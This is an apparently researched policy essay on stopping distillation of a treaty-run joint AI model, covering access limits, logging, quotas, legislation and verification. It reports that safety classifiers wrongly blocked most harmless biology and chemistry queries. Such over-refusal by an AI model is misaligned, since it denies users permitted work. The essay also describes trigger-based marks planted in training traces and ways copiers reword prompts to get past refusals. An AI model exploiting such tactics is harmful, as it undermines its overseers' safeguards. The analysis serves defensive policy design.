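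Ma and colleagues marked the teacher's traces by using a rewriting model to add an arbitrary association between a trigger and a target to 10% of them. A student trained on the traces learns the association along with the mathematics. An investigator who knows the trigger can then prompt a suspect model with it and see whether the target appears.

With 20 questions, this test identified 99% to 100% of distilled students in repeated trials on three models. With five questions, it identified 98% to 100% for two of the models but only 55% for the third, a 3B Llama student. It wrongly flagged between zero and 2% of models that hadn't learned from the teacher. Older marks did much worse. One that replaced words with synonyms identified nearly every student, but with 20 questions it also wrongly flagged almost every model that hadn't learned from the teacher. Another, which favoured certain words,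 almost never showed up in the two Llama students.

These rates come from 100 trials per model, in which the researchers varied the questions they put to the same few models. Even zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. If the rate were 2% and inspectors tested one model from each of nine founding states, the chance of at least one false accusation would be

$$1 - 0.98^9 \approx 17\%$$

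The inspectors could reduce this risk by using several independent marks and repeating any positive test.

The evidence on whether marks last is mixed. Javaheri and colleagues warn that methods based on subtle patterns in text often fail when someone rephrases it. Ma and colleagues' mark survived paraphrasing and two other attempts to remove it, all three of which made the student worse at mathematics. It may last longer because it is a learned fact instead of a statistical pattern. But Ma and colleagues tested it only on students trained by supervised fine-tuning, and assumed that the student's trainer didn't know what the mark was.

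PART also makes its students detectable, because they rarely write "Hmm" or "Wait". Ding and colleagues report that counting such words detects 88.3% of these students, with a 1% false positive rate. A low count would be weak evidence in a dispute between states, since a model trained on any tidy text might avoid the same words.

Even a reliable mark shows only that a model has learned from the teacher's text, not who collected the text or whether they meant to train on it. Officials will publish some of the joint model's answers, and other developers will collect them with other training data from the web, as DeepSeek says it did with text from OpenAI's models. A joint lab could give each member a different mark, which would at least show whose answers a student had learned from.

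### Altered answers in a joint lab

A company can decide on its own to give a suspicious customer worse answers. Libon and colleagues cite a leak of Claude Code's source code, which revealed that Anthropic's service silently added made-up tool definitions to some sessions to defend against distillation. A member of a joint lab, unlike a company's customer, would expect a say in such a decision.

The "Intelsat for AGI" draft doesn't specify who could approve altering a member's answers. If it counted as an ordinary decision, the US could order it alone with its 52% of the vote, and an ally might never find out. If it required the founders' agreement, a targeted founder would hear about it in the meeting. A panel of inspectors from several states could approve an alteration in secret for a limited time and disclose it afterwards. But the member would have relied on worse answers, perhaps in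 its hospitals or defence ministry, before anyone had proved that the member broke a rule.

Altering everyone's answers equally would be fairer but would cause more errors. On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling raised the teacher's error rate from 12.8% to 17.9%, or 40% more wrong answers. If accuracy on official work fell by as many percentage points, a government that sent 10 million requests a day would get about 500,000 more wrong answers daily.

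A targeted member could detect a loss of this size by giving the model the same kind of problems as another member and comparing results. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 87.2% and 82.1% accuracy, at the usual 5% significance level, each member would need about 800 problems with known answers. This test wouldn't detect PART or TARS, because they don't change final answers. The members would have to compare the explanations as well, and might notice that only one of them ever received explanations that expressed doubt.

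The secure hardware that protects the weights could also expose secret alterations, since it checks the software before the machine receives the key. If every founder had to approve that software, the operator couldn't add an altering program without their knowledge. The operator could still change $\lambda$ for one account in an approved program, so the hardware would have to check that setting too.

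Trust might suffer even if the alterations were legal and public. Dao and colleagues had reviewers examine 50 GSM8K traces from CALA and 50 from antidistillation sampling without knowing which method produced each. Only 36 of the CALA traces and 31 of the antidistillation sampling traces were strictly valid. The audit didn't include unaltered traces, so some of the flaws may have come from the teacher model rather than the alterations. Still, an official who uses the explanation to check the answer needs a sound explanation. TARS presents a different problem because it first deletes expressions of uncertainty, which are often what a careful reader most wants to see.

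PART, TARS and the rewriting method are also little use to a lab that already hides its model's reasoning from members, because they change the reasoning and leave the final answer correct. To make its output train a student badly, such a lab would have to alter the final answers, which are what members pay for.

A hidden mark would be easier to reconcile with a treaty. All members could know that the lab marks its answers, as long as the people who train their models don't know what the marks are. The marks would have to be harmless, because an arbitrary association in a tenth of the traces could otherwise mislead a reader. Inspectors would also need permission to query each member's models, including any that a government keeps for secret work.

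## Claude Mythos Preview: limiting who may query a model and how much

A lab that gives its users complete, unaltered answers can still limit who gets them and how many. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but limited who could use it instead of putting it on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic wanted the people who maintain important software to fix such flaws before attackers had similar models. The announcement doesn't mention distillation.

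### From about 50 organisations to an application form

Anthropic first gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model for defensive work, such as scanning their own and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. After using the credits, they would pay $25 per million tokens of prompts and $125 per million tokens of output.

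| Date in 2026 | Who could use Mythos models |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries, once they met security requirements |
| 9 June | The same users, who could now upgrade to Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Nobody could use Mythos 5, after the US government barred foreigners from it |
| Later in the summer | A set of US organisations, with the government's approval |
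| 6 October | Security professionals who pass Anthropic's checks, including individuals |

The June suspension matters for a joint lab because one government decided who could query the model. Partners abroad had met Anthropic's requirements, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. If a joint lab ran its model in one country, that country's export rules could cut off the other members, regardless of the treaty's voting rules.

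By October, Anthropic had replaced the list of partners with an application process. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers. The lowest is for defensive work and has no default limit on users, and Anthropic promises a decision in two days. The second is for teams that test systems by attacking them, and allows up to 75 users per organisation. The third is for work such as testing power grids, and allows up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each third-tier application with the US government. Organisations applying for the upper two tiers must confirm that they do background checks and control the devices their staff use.

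Most of the model's ability had already reached the public in June through Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has safeguards that route requests on certain subjects to a weaker model. Anthropic says the two perform effectively the same in the more than 95% of sessions where no request is rerouted. So after June the restriction protected the model's skills in hacking and biology, while a rival that wanted its general ability could try to copy Fable 5.

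Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes a handful of people in a private online forum who got into Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement, even though access was limited to a small first group. They reportedly used it regularly after that, though not for security work. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems.

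Each new organisation adds its own staff and contractors to the people who might let someone in. If each has a 1% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among $n$ organisations is

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

which is about 40% for 50 organisations and 87% for 200. A joint lab with nine founders would look safer by this measure (about 9%), but a government has dozens of ministries and agencies, and each of those has vendors.

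### OpenAI's thirteen-day preview

OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices, citing security, asked the company to give the model only to government-approved partners at first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

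The preview started on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said it had told the government who the partners were. It also said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, partly because it keeps the best tools from "global partners". After government testing, OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official who denied that OpenAI had needed permission.

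A 13-day preview would delay copying by only about 13 days. Alibaba's alleged campaign against Claude averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, or about 8.3 million in 13 days. At that rate, a collector kept out during the preview could gather the same number in the first 13 days of public sale.

Some observers expected worries about distillation to lead to longer restrictions. Urwin (2026), in *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*, suggested that companies could replace broad releases with alliances that share a model among a few members. Epoch AI thinks that rivals short of chips would find it harder to keep up if the leading companies sold their best models only to selected customers. That seems right, but the releases of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 are poor tests of it, because both companies were worried about hacking and each had a comparable model on public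 sale within about two months.

### When the likely copier is inside the circle

Identity checks can block outsiders but not authorized customers. Among Anthropic's first partners, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA all build their own AI models, and Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to develop competing ones. Anthropic gave them access anyway because flaws in their software could harm many other people. A joint lab would have even less choice about granting access, because the members best able to train a student model are the ones with the most chips and engineers, which the project itself needs.

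Limiting access to a few members makes copying easier to trace. If another model turned up with the joint model's hidden mark, the lab would have nine suspects instead of thousands, and a member that was caught could lose access to later models. But the limit also makes a member's collected answers more valuable, because outsiders have no other way to get them. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has copied an ability from an American model, other Chinese developers can copy it from that developer. One careless or disloyal member could therefore let the joint model's abilities spread to the outsiders the limit was meant to exclude.

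The lab could instead vary access among members. A member with few advanced chips can't do much with a trillion tokens of answers, so it could safely have a generous allowance, while a member with large data centres would get a smaller one. This would put the strictest limit on the US, which could probably vote the plan down under the "Intelsat for AGI" draft.

### How many tokens is too many?

To set an allowance, the lab would need to know how much text it takes to train a useful student model. The best-known figures vary by a factor of 400.

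| Collection | Tokens | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's answers, used to train its students | About 4 billion (Epoch AI) | DeepSeek's own numbers agree: 800,000 answers averaging 5,355 tokens make 4.3 billion |
| DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning data | 6.4 billion (CNAS, which credits Epoch AI) | Equal to 8,000 tokens for each of the 800,000 answers |
| The campaign against Google's Gemini | 1 to 2.5 billion (CNAS) | Over 100,000 prompts, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each |
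| Moonshot and MiniMax's use of Claude | 150 to 400 billion (Interconnects) | 16.4 million exchanges, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, rounded |

The top two rows cover the same set of answers and differ only in average answer length. DeepSeek published the shorter length, so 6.4 billion is probably too high. The other two rows use Lambert's assumed exchange length and count everything collected, whereas the DeepSeek figures count only the answers the developer kept.

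Now suppose that a member government has 50,000 officials who each send the joint model 40 queries a day and get answers of 2,000 tokens. Together they receive

$$50{,}000 \times 40 \times 2{,}000 = 4 \times 10^9 \text{ tokens a day}$$

and pass 6.4 billion on the second day. To keep them below that total for a year of 250 working days, the lab would have to limit each official to

$$\frac{6.4 \times 10^9}{50{,}000 \times 250} = 512 \text{ tokens a day}$$

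or fewer than 400 words. That is one full answer every four days, for people who would otherwise ask for 40 a day. With DeepSeek's own total of 4.3 billion, the limit would be 344 tokens.

No government would pay for a model on those terms. An allowance large enough for ordinary office work has to be far larger than the amount of text DeepSeek needed. At their normal rate, these officials would receive a trillion tokens a year.

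Charging for answers wouldn't restrain a state either. Even at Mythos Preview's price, 6.4 billion tokens of output cost $800,000. Anthropic strictly limited who could use the model, but it was generous with the amount of use it allowed. Spent entirely on output, its partners' $100 million of credits would have bought 800 billion tokens, an average of 16 billion for each of the first 50 organisations.

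### Why the total is a poor measure

Most of the trillion tokens would be of little use for training a student model. Officials mainly want letters, summaries and translations, which a good open-weight model can already write, and after the first few hundred letters from one template, more of them add almost nothing. Interconnects calls quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact" even for text that a company collected deliberately. A lab that monitored only the total number of tokens would worry most about the member with the largest civil service.

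A model can learn a lot from a small, well-chosen training set. The narrow imitation of ChatGPT used only 6,000 questions and answers, and the web agent trained on Gemini's work learned from 2,322 successful attempts. At 2,000 tokens per answer, the 6,000 answers would come to 12 million tokens. With a limit of 512 tokens each per day, the 50,000 officials would still receive a total of 25.6 million tokens daily. A determined member could therefore collect a set of that size in half a day, even under a quota that made the model nearly useless for office work.

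Token quotas also do little to limit some uses of a teacher model. When a member asks the joint model to grade a student model's work, the answer may be a single number. At ten tokens per grade, the same 25.6 million tokens would cover over 2.5 million grades a day. To limit this, the lab would have to count prompts and hidden reasoning as well as visible answers, but then an official who asked for a summary of a long report would use up the allowance much faster.

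### Limits by subject

The lab could instead leave routine work unlimited and ration only queries on subjects where the joint model is well ahead of open-weight models. Anthropic already does something like this with Fable 5, but it blocks flagged requests entirely instead of rationing them. Classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for signs of distillation. When one of them flags a request in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. API customers get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to answer.

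Honest users lose some good answers as a result. Anthropic says the classifiers sometimes catch harmless requests, and at launch they diverted most questions about biology and chemistry. A public health institute could lose the strongest model for most of its work, while a ministry of transport might hardly be affected.

A fourth classifier is more relevant to a joint lab. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as covering work that would speed up the development of frontier AI, such as building systems for training very large models or designing AI chips. At first, Anthropic didn't show users when this safeguard was acting. After complaints, it made the safeguard visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. Visible refusals also help a copier learn which prompts to reword. A joint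 lab would have to accept that, since its members would be unlikely to agree to secret limits on a model they own.

A subject quota above zero is harder to set. Suppose 2% of the 50,000 officials' queries are on advanced science and engineering. That makes 40,000 queries a day, or 20 billion tokens a year. If the lab allowed one billion tokens a year, it would answer 2,000 queries a day and turn away 19 out of 20. This would anger the member's scientists, and the member could still collect 500,000 advanced answers a year, far more than the narrow experiments needed.

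### Review of large jobs

A person or another model could also check requests before the member gets the answers. OpenAI does this for the riskiest requests to GPT-5.6. If a classifier detects a possible violation of OpenAI's rules on hacking or biology, the system can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and withhold the answer if that model flags it. OpenAI warns that some answers will take longer and that the safeguards may block legitimate work, because attack and defence can look alike at first.

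A review aimed at distillation would have to look at batches of requests, since a single request for a worked solution is harmless. The lab could ask members to explain any job above, say, 10,000 similar prompts before running it. A statistics office that wanted to classify a million survey replies could describe the survey and show a sample, so the review would mostly just delay its work. Anthropic's published targets for vetting organisations, which give a rough idea of the delay, are two days for the lowest tier and two weeks for the second, though waits are currently longer because of high demand. Reviewing a job should be quicker than vetting an organisation, but a ministry in a crisis couldn't wait even two days.

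This would catch a careless copier, but a careful one would divide the job among its staff. To build a set the size of DeepSeek's in a year, 50,000 officials would need only 16 answers each, too few for any per-account threshold to detect. Reviewers would need logs to examine all of the member's traffic together.

### Full logging

Anthropic introduced compulsory logs with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It began keeping prompts and answers for these models for 30 days, including those of the many business customers whose arrangements had previously let them use its models without Anthropic keeping either. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse shows up only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of versions of a forbidden prompt hoping one will work. By default, no employee can read the logs. A small group of approved reviewers can read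 them in cases such as an automatic alert, and the system records each time they do.

Banks, hospitals and other regulated customers struggled with this, because strict rules govern who may see their information. Anthropic responded with a different design, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the logs for signs of misuse and sends any alerts to the customer, so no one at Anthropic has to read the logs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer then has to find staff to deal with the alerts.

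The design suits a bank that fears a rogue employee or a stolen password. It would be useless against a government deliberately copying the model, because the government would receive the alerts about itself. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes an alternative that would fit a joint lab better. OpenAI's system also lets customers keep their data on their own machines, but it sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without revealing the prompts or answers. A joint lab could receive such a signal and then ask the member to explain it. OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers in August, and the signal can't show what the answers were for because it reveals no text.

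Thirty days is also too short for this purpose. If a member spread its collection evenly over a year, the logs would never hold more than a twelfth of it. Keeping the logs longer would take little storage, since a trillion tokens of answers take up only about four terabytes, but a year of a government's questions would be a valuable target for spies. The members could encrypt the logs and split the key, as they would for the weights.

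### Workspaces that answers can't leave

The most restrictive option is to let people use the model only on computers that the lab controls, and to check whatever they take out. Anthropic's security programme has a commercial version of this. A security company can apply to offer a "managed service", in which its staff use Claude to work for a client. The client gets the finished report but never writes a prompt or sees the model's raw output. In October, Anthropic was accepting applications for such services, but not yet for products that let a client prompt the model freely.

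The arrangement makes distillation by the client very difficult, but shifts the risk to the security company, whose staff see everything. In a joint lab, the lab's own staff would take that role. A member would describe what it wanted and receive a finished design or analysis, much as the members of MAGIC would receive a new medicine. It could not ask the model follow-up questions directly, and would have to reveal its problem to people from other countries.

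A less drastic version would let officials question the model themselves in a guarded room, with no way to save or send the answers. Someone copying text by hand at 40 words a minute for eight hours could take out about 25,600 tokens a day. At that rate, copying 6.4 billion tokens would take 1,000 people a year. With phone cameras, seven people could do it in a year if each took a picture of 500 words every five seconds. The guards would have to keep out every camera, and even then two people copying by hand could take out a 12-million-token set in about a year.

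The rooms would suit a few hundred scientists with very hard questions, but not a tax office. They would also rule out most agents, because an agent that repairs a ministry's software, for example, has to send its changes to the ministry's computers. Interconnects considers a similar step in which companies would stop selling API access and offer their best models only inside their own products. It expects no leading company to risk this soon, because customers depend on the API.

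A joint lab could combine the two kinds of access. Officials would have nearly unlimited use of an older model and would go to a guarded room to use the newest one. A rival could learn little from the older model's answers that it couldn't learn from open-weight models. Anthropic's practice of passing flagged requests to Opus 4.8 shows that a weaker model can fill in for a stronger one without cutting the user off. The members would still have to accept that most of their ministries would work with the older model, while companies elsewhere might be selling a better one to the public.

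## The American measures of 2026 against distillation, and what a treaty clause would need

A joint lab that serves ministries in their own offices can slow copying but can't rule it out. It would also need a rule against training on its model's answers, so that it could act against a member that did so. No general law provides one. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes distillation as legal and common in many countries. The American measures of 2026 target particular ways of doing it.

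### Terms of service and the April memorandum

OpenAI restricts customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Anthropic forbids training competing systems without its permission. These contract terms allow distillation that the company approves. CNAS notes, for instance, that OpenAI offers business customers tools for training their own models on its output.

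If a customer breaks a company's terms, the company can sue or close the account, but neither has much effect on a foreign developer that signed up under a false name. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that American laws against computer fraud and trade-secret theft are probably also too weak to stop coordinated, state-linked campaigns.

On 23 April 2026, in memorandum NSTM-4 to federal departments, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the government committed to telling AI companies about the actors and their tactics, helping companies coordinate, developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. The memorandum created no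 offence or penalty. The next day, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Congress has considered going further. Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283 on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version a week later. The vote was 43 to 0, according to *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a page on the legislation tracker The Lobby.

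The introduced text, U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also do at least one of the following:

- get round access controls, identity checks or geographic limits
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
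- break terms that specifically forbid using the model's output to train or improve another model

Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, pattern and timing, their concentration on particular skills, the use of coordinated accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. Training on a model's outputs with the owner's permission does not count as an attack.

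The State Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to assess which foreign entities had carried out attacks or sold fraudulent accounts. It would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those responsible for attacks in the past year. A committee of officials would then vote on adding offenders, and affiliates linked to them by at least 50% ownership, to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed foreign organisations. In the introduced text, this vote covers only attacks that happen after the first assessment, so the campaigns of 2025 and early 2026 wouldn't trigger it. The president could choose to freeze attackers' property in the US, including for earlier attacks.

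The table applies the introduced text to six cases.

| Case | Would the bill cover it? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company uses false accounts to train a model on Claude's answers | Yes |
| A Japanese company trains a rival model on Claude's answers, against Anthropic's terms | Yes, since the attack itself makes any foreign company an "entity of concern" |
| An American company does the same | No, since the penalties apply only to foreigners |
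| A business uses the distillation tools that OpenAI offers it | No, since OpenAI allows it |
| An American company trains a model on Kimi K3's answers | No, since K3 is a Chinese open-weight model |
| A founding government trains a model on the joint model's answers | Probably not, unless the model has an American owner whose terms forbid it |

The bill isn't law. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated in May that carrying it out would cost $35 million through 2031, if Congress provided the money. Just Security reported that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

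Congress hasn't settled on a definition either. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, that would have NIST, the government's standards institute, define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for preventing one. NIST would have to distinguish attacks from ordinary sharing among developers of open models.

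### The talks in Chengdu and the charge of a double standard

American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. Three people familiar with the talks told Reuters the Americans had warned that collecting a model's answers could in some cases amount to intellectual-property theft. An American official said the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against real intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

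China's commerce ministry took a harder line after the September advisory. In the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) report that a spokesperson called distillation "essentially a neutral technical approach" that American companies use too. The spokesperson said the American accusation had no legal basis and showed a double standard, and promised countermeasures if Washington used it to suppress Chinese companies.

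The American case is strongest when it doesn't object to training on a model's output in itself, which H.R. 8283 describes as a legitimate research method when authorised. The complaint is that companies lied about who they were, used a service that was closed to them and broke its terms of use. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the October bill, adds an economic argument. By his own estimate, a rival can stay six to 12 months behind the American companies for 5% to 10% of the spending. He thinks it can save its money and overtake them if their investment falters.

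The best Chinese reply is that, apart from the use of false accounts, the offence is a breach of a private company's rule against helping its competitors. H.R. 8283 would let the president freeze a foreign company's property for that breach. American developers also face lawsuits from publishers, artists and others who say the developers trained models on their work without permission or payment. A developer that did so is in a weak position to forbid others to train on its models' output.

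The ministry also argues that American companies distil Chinese models. This is less persuasive, because many of those models are open-weight and anyone can use them without a false account. The lawsuits are a better comparison, but they don't excuse the fraud. The two governments might agree to punish fraudulent access and still disagree about training on honestly obtained outputs, which is the case that matters for a joint lab.

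### Why these rules miss a member state

A member of a joint lab has lawful access, so the only test in H.R. 8283 it could fail is the one about breaking the lab's terms, and only if those terms forbade training on the model's answers. As a part owner, the member might even argue that it had authorised its own use.

Ordinary terms of service would be a poor place for the ban because the operator could rewrite them. Under the "Intelsat for AGI" draft, that might let the US decide alone what the other founders may do. The Center for Data Innovation makes a related criticism of H.R. 8283. It considers the bill's definition too broad because the definition relies heavily on breaches of terms of service.

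A state may also be immune from suit in another country's courts. Many courts make an exception for commercial dealings, and buying API access might count as one, but a defence ministry would surely contest that. Even a lab that won would have trouble collecting damages. The founding agreement binds the states themselves, so it should contain the ban, waive their immunity, and set up a body to judge breaches.

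### Which training to forbid

A ban on all training with the joint model's answers would be simple to write but would forbid a lot of harmless work. A tax office might want a small, cheap model to sort its letters, and the easiest way to build one is to have the joint model label some examples. Synthetic data is now an ordinary part of AI development.

Companies deal with this by forbidding only "competing" models. That protects their sales, but it isn't obvious what competes with a model that several governments own. A treaty could instead forbid members from using the answers to train general-purpose models or models with listed dangerous skills, such as hacking, and allow other uses if the member declares them. Exempting small amounts of data wouldn't be safe for the listed skills, because a few thousand good examples can teach a narrow skill.

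The clause would have to define what counts as an answer. Reuters describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another model translate them, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. If the clause covered only the original text, a party could easily evade it by translating or paraphrasing the answers. The definition should also cover grading and data cleaning by the joint model, because a student model can benefit from both without training on any text the joint model wrote.

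A harder case is when an engineer asks the joint model to fix the software that trains another model. The word "improve" in H.R. 8283 might cover this, even though none of the joint model's answers go into the other model's training data. Members may want to keep such a useful service, so they should decide openly whether to allow it.

Some joint answers will also reach the web and get into training data by accident. The clause could limit punishment to members that knowingly trained on them or failed to take reasonable steps to keep them out, such as filtering out text the lab had marked.

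### Companies, allies and released students

A ministry could obey the ban itself but pass the answers it receives to a national AI company. The treaty would have to require each member to bind its companies, universities and contractors by law, and to take responsibility for their compliance. The 50% ownership test in H.R. 8283 works for corporate groups but would not cover a private company that follows a government's instructions, so the treaty would also need a test of control. H.R. 8283 has one for entities under the direction of organisations in countries of concern. Countries that buy access without joining would have to accept the same ban in their contracts, because a member could otherwise get the answers through an ally.

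If a member releases a student model openly, others can copy it, and penalties on named companies can't easily stop that spread, as Just Security points out. A treaty can forbid members to publish a student's weights, but it can't recall weights that are already public.

The clause must also say what the other members may do after a student's weights are released publicly. If they have to avoid the student and everything trained on it, they will be worse off than outsiders who never signed. If they may use it freely, a member could publish a student through a friendly company and then train on it legally. One solution is to lift the ban after the release for everyone except the member responsible and anyone who helped.

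### Proof and penalties

H.R. 8283 lets American officials infer a collector's purpose from its traffic, but a government's normal use can produce similar traffic. The finished model's skills are also poor evidence, since a developer could have copied them or developed them through its own focused work. A hidden mark in the joint model's text could show that a student model had learned from it, but not who had collected it.

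The clause should therefore forbid the training, whatever its effect. If the treaty punished copying only when it made a substantial difference, every case would repeat the dispute over Kimi K3.

Evidence from traffic or a hidden mark could justify an inspection, and a panel from several states could judge the result. If a member refused to admit inspectors, the panel could count the refusal against it. The accused member would need a right to reply, but not a vote.

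Just Security argues for leaving penalties to the president's discretion, because a government that can delay or withdraw a penalty has something to bargain with. But discretion also lets a government withhold a penalty for diplomatic reasons. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that an American panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Members of a joint lab would depend on one another for trade and defence as well as AI, so they would often have similar reasons to overlook a breach, especially one by the strongest member.

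A fixed scale of penalties would be harder to bargain away. Any proven breach might reduce the member's allowance, and a serious one might end its access to new models for a set time. The lab could also withhold advanced chips and require the member to delete the student. A state that already has a good student may need chips more than answers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. But the threat of losing chips would have little effect on the US, whose companies design most of them.

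### Inspecting data and computing records

A treaty clause could require members to declare their large training runs and any run that used the joint model's answers. The lab's logs would contain every answer the model had given a member, so software could search the member's training data for matching passages without anyone reading the logs or the data. This would catch direct copies but probably not translations. Inspectors would also have to ask where each dataset came from and, for reinforcement learning, what produced the rewards.

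A member could show the inspectors clean data and train on something else. To check, they could take saved versions of the model from different points in its training, repeat the steps between two of them on the declared data, and see whether the weights nearly match. Suppose a run has 1,000 such segments and the member used hidden answers in 20 of them. If inspectors repeat 100 segments chosen at random, each of the 20 has a 90% chance of escaping, so the chance of catching at least one is about

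$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

The check would cost a tenth as much computation as the original run, and would work only if the member had kept exact records.

Undeclared runs are a bigger problem, because fine-tuning takes little computation. Training DeepSeek's 32B student took about $2.5 \times 10^{21}$ operations, not counting its base model. At $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second per chip, 64 chips could do that in about 27 hours. For a state with 10,000 chips, this is about 0.002% of a year's computing, far too little to stand out in its records. Even the whole R1 project, for which DeepSeek reported 147,000 hours of processor time without the base model, would take less than 0.2% of the year's computing.

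*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most detailed treaty draft on verification. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above $10^{22}$. These limits depend on the amount of computation, not on where the training data came from. DeepSeek's 32B student would need no approval if inspectors counted only the fine-tuning, but it would probably be illegal if they also counted Alibaba's training of the base model. A treaty with such limits would have to specify which training counts and what to do about base models that people had already downloaded.

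Scher and colleagues at MIRI think verification is practical because frontier AI takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. That reasoning doesn't apply to a small fine-tuning run. Their other methods might do better, since parties could demand inspections of suspicious sites and use interviews and whistleblowers to enforce limits on research. Training a student model in secret would take people to collect the answers, prepare the data and run the training, and any of them might talk. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information. A government would be especially reluctant to show foreigners the training data for a military model.

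No international agreement in force appears to forbid distillation. The US and China did agree in September to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November, the US Treasury secretary said their presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The two countries might use the safety channel to discuss distillation, but a ban with inspectors would require much more.

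### Why a member might comply anyway

Since inspectors could easily miss a small student model, the treaty would depend heavily on members not wanting to build one. A member with good access to the joint model gains little from an inferior copy, unless it fears losing that access.

Suppose the joint model is worth $V$ a year to a member, which sees a chance $s$ of losing access in any year for reasons unrelated to distillation, such as a trade dispute. A secret student would cost $c$ a year and do a fraction $f$ of the joint model's work. The lab would discover it with probability $d$ and suspend the member, which would keep the student. Building the student then changes the member's expected benefit by

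$$s f V - (1-s)\,d\,(1-f)\,V - c$$

Here $sfV$ is the student's value as insurance, and the middle term is the expected loss from discovery. If the student does 70% of the joint model's work, costs 3% of $V$ and has a 20% chance of discovery, building it is worthwhile once the member puts its chance of losing access above about 12%. If the student improves to 90%, the threshold falls to about 5%, because a member with a good copy loses little if it is suspended. If the lab could make the member delete a discovered student, the threshold for the 70% student would rise to about 26%, but a government could easily hide a spare copy.

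The numbers are invented, but the June suspension of Mythos 5 gave American allies a reason to worry about $s$. As another reason, Chen and Li mention a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute its latest model to test before release. The refusal led some in the British government to fear that companies were going along with American protectionism.

A treaty could reduce that fear by allowing suspension only after an independent panel had found a breach, and by running the model in several countries so that no single government could switch it off for the others. These safeguards would delay the penalty, and a member under investigation could keep collecting answers in the meantime. The lab could limit that member's access to the newest model during the inquiry while letting the member's hospitals and tax offices use an older one.

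Assured access would do less to restrain a government that wants a model for work the joint lab refuses to do, such as planning cyberattacks, because that government would have a reason to build a copy even if the service were completely reliable.
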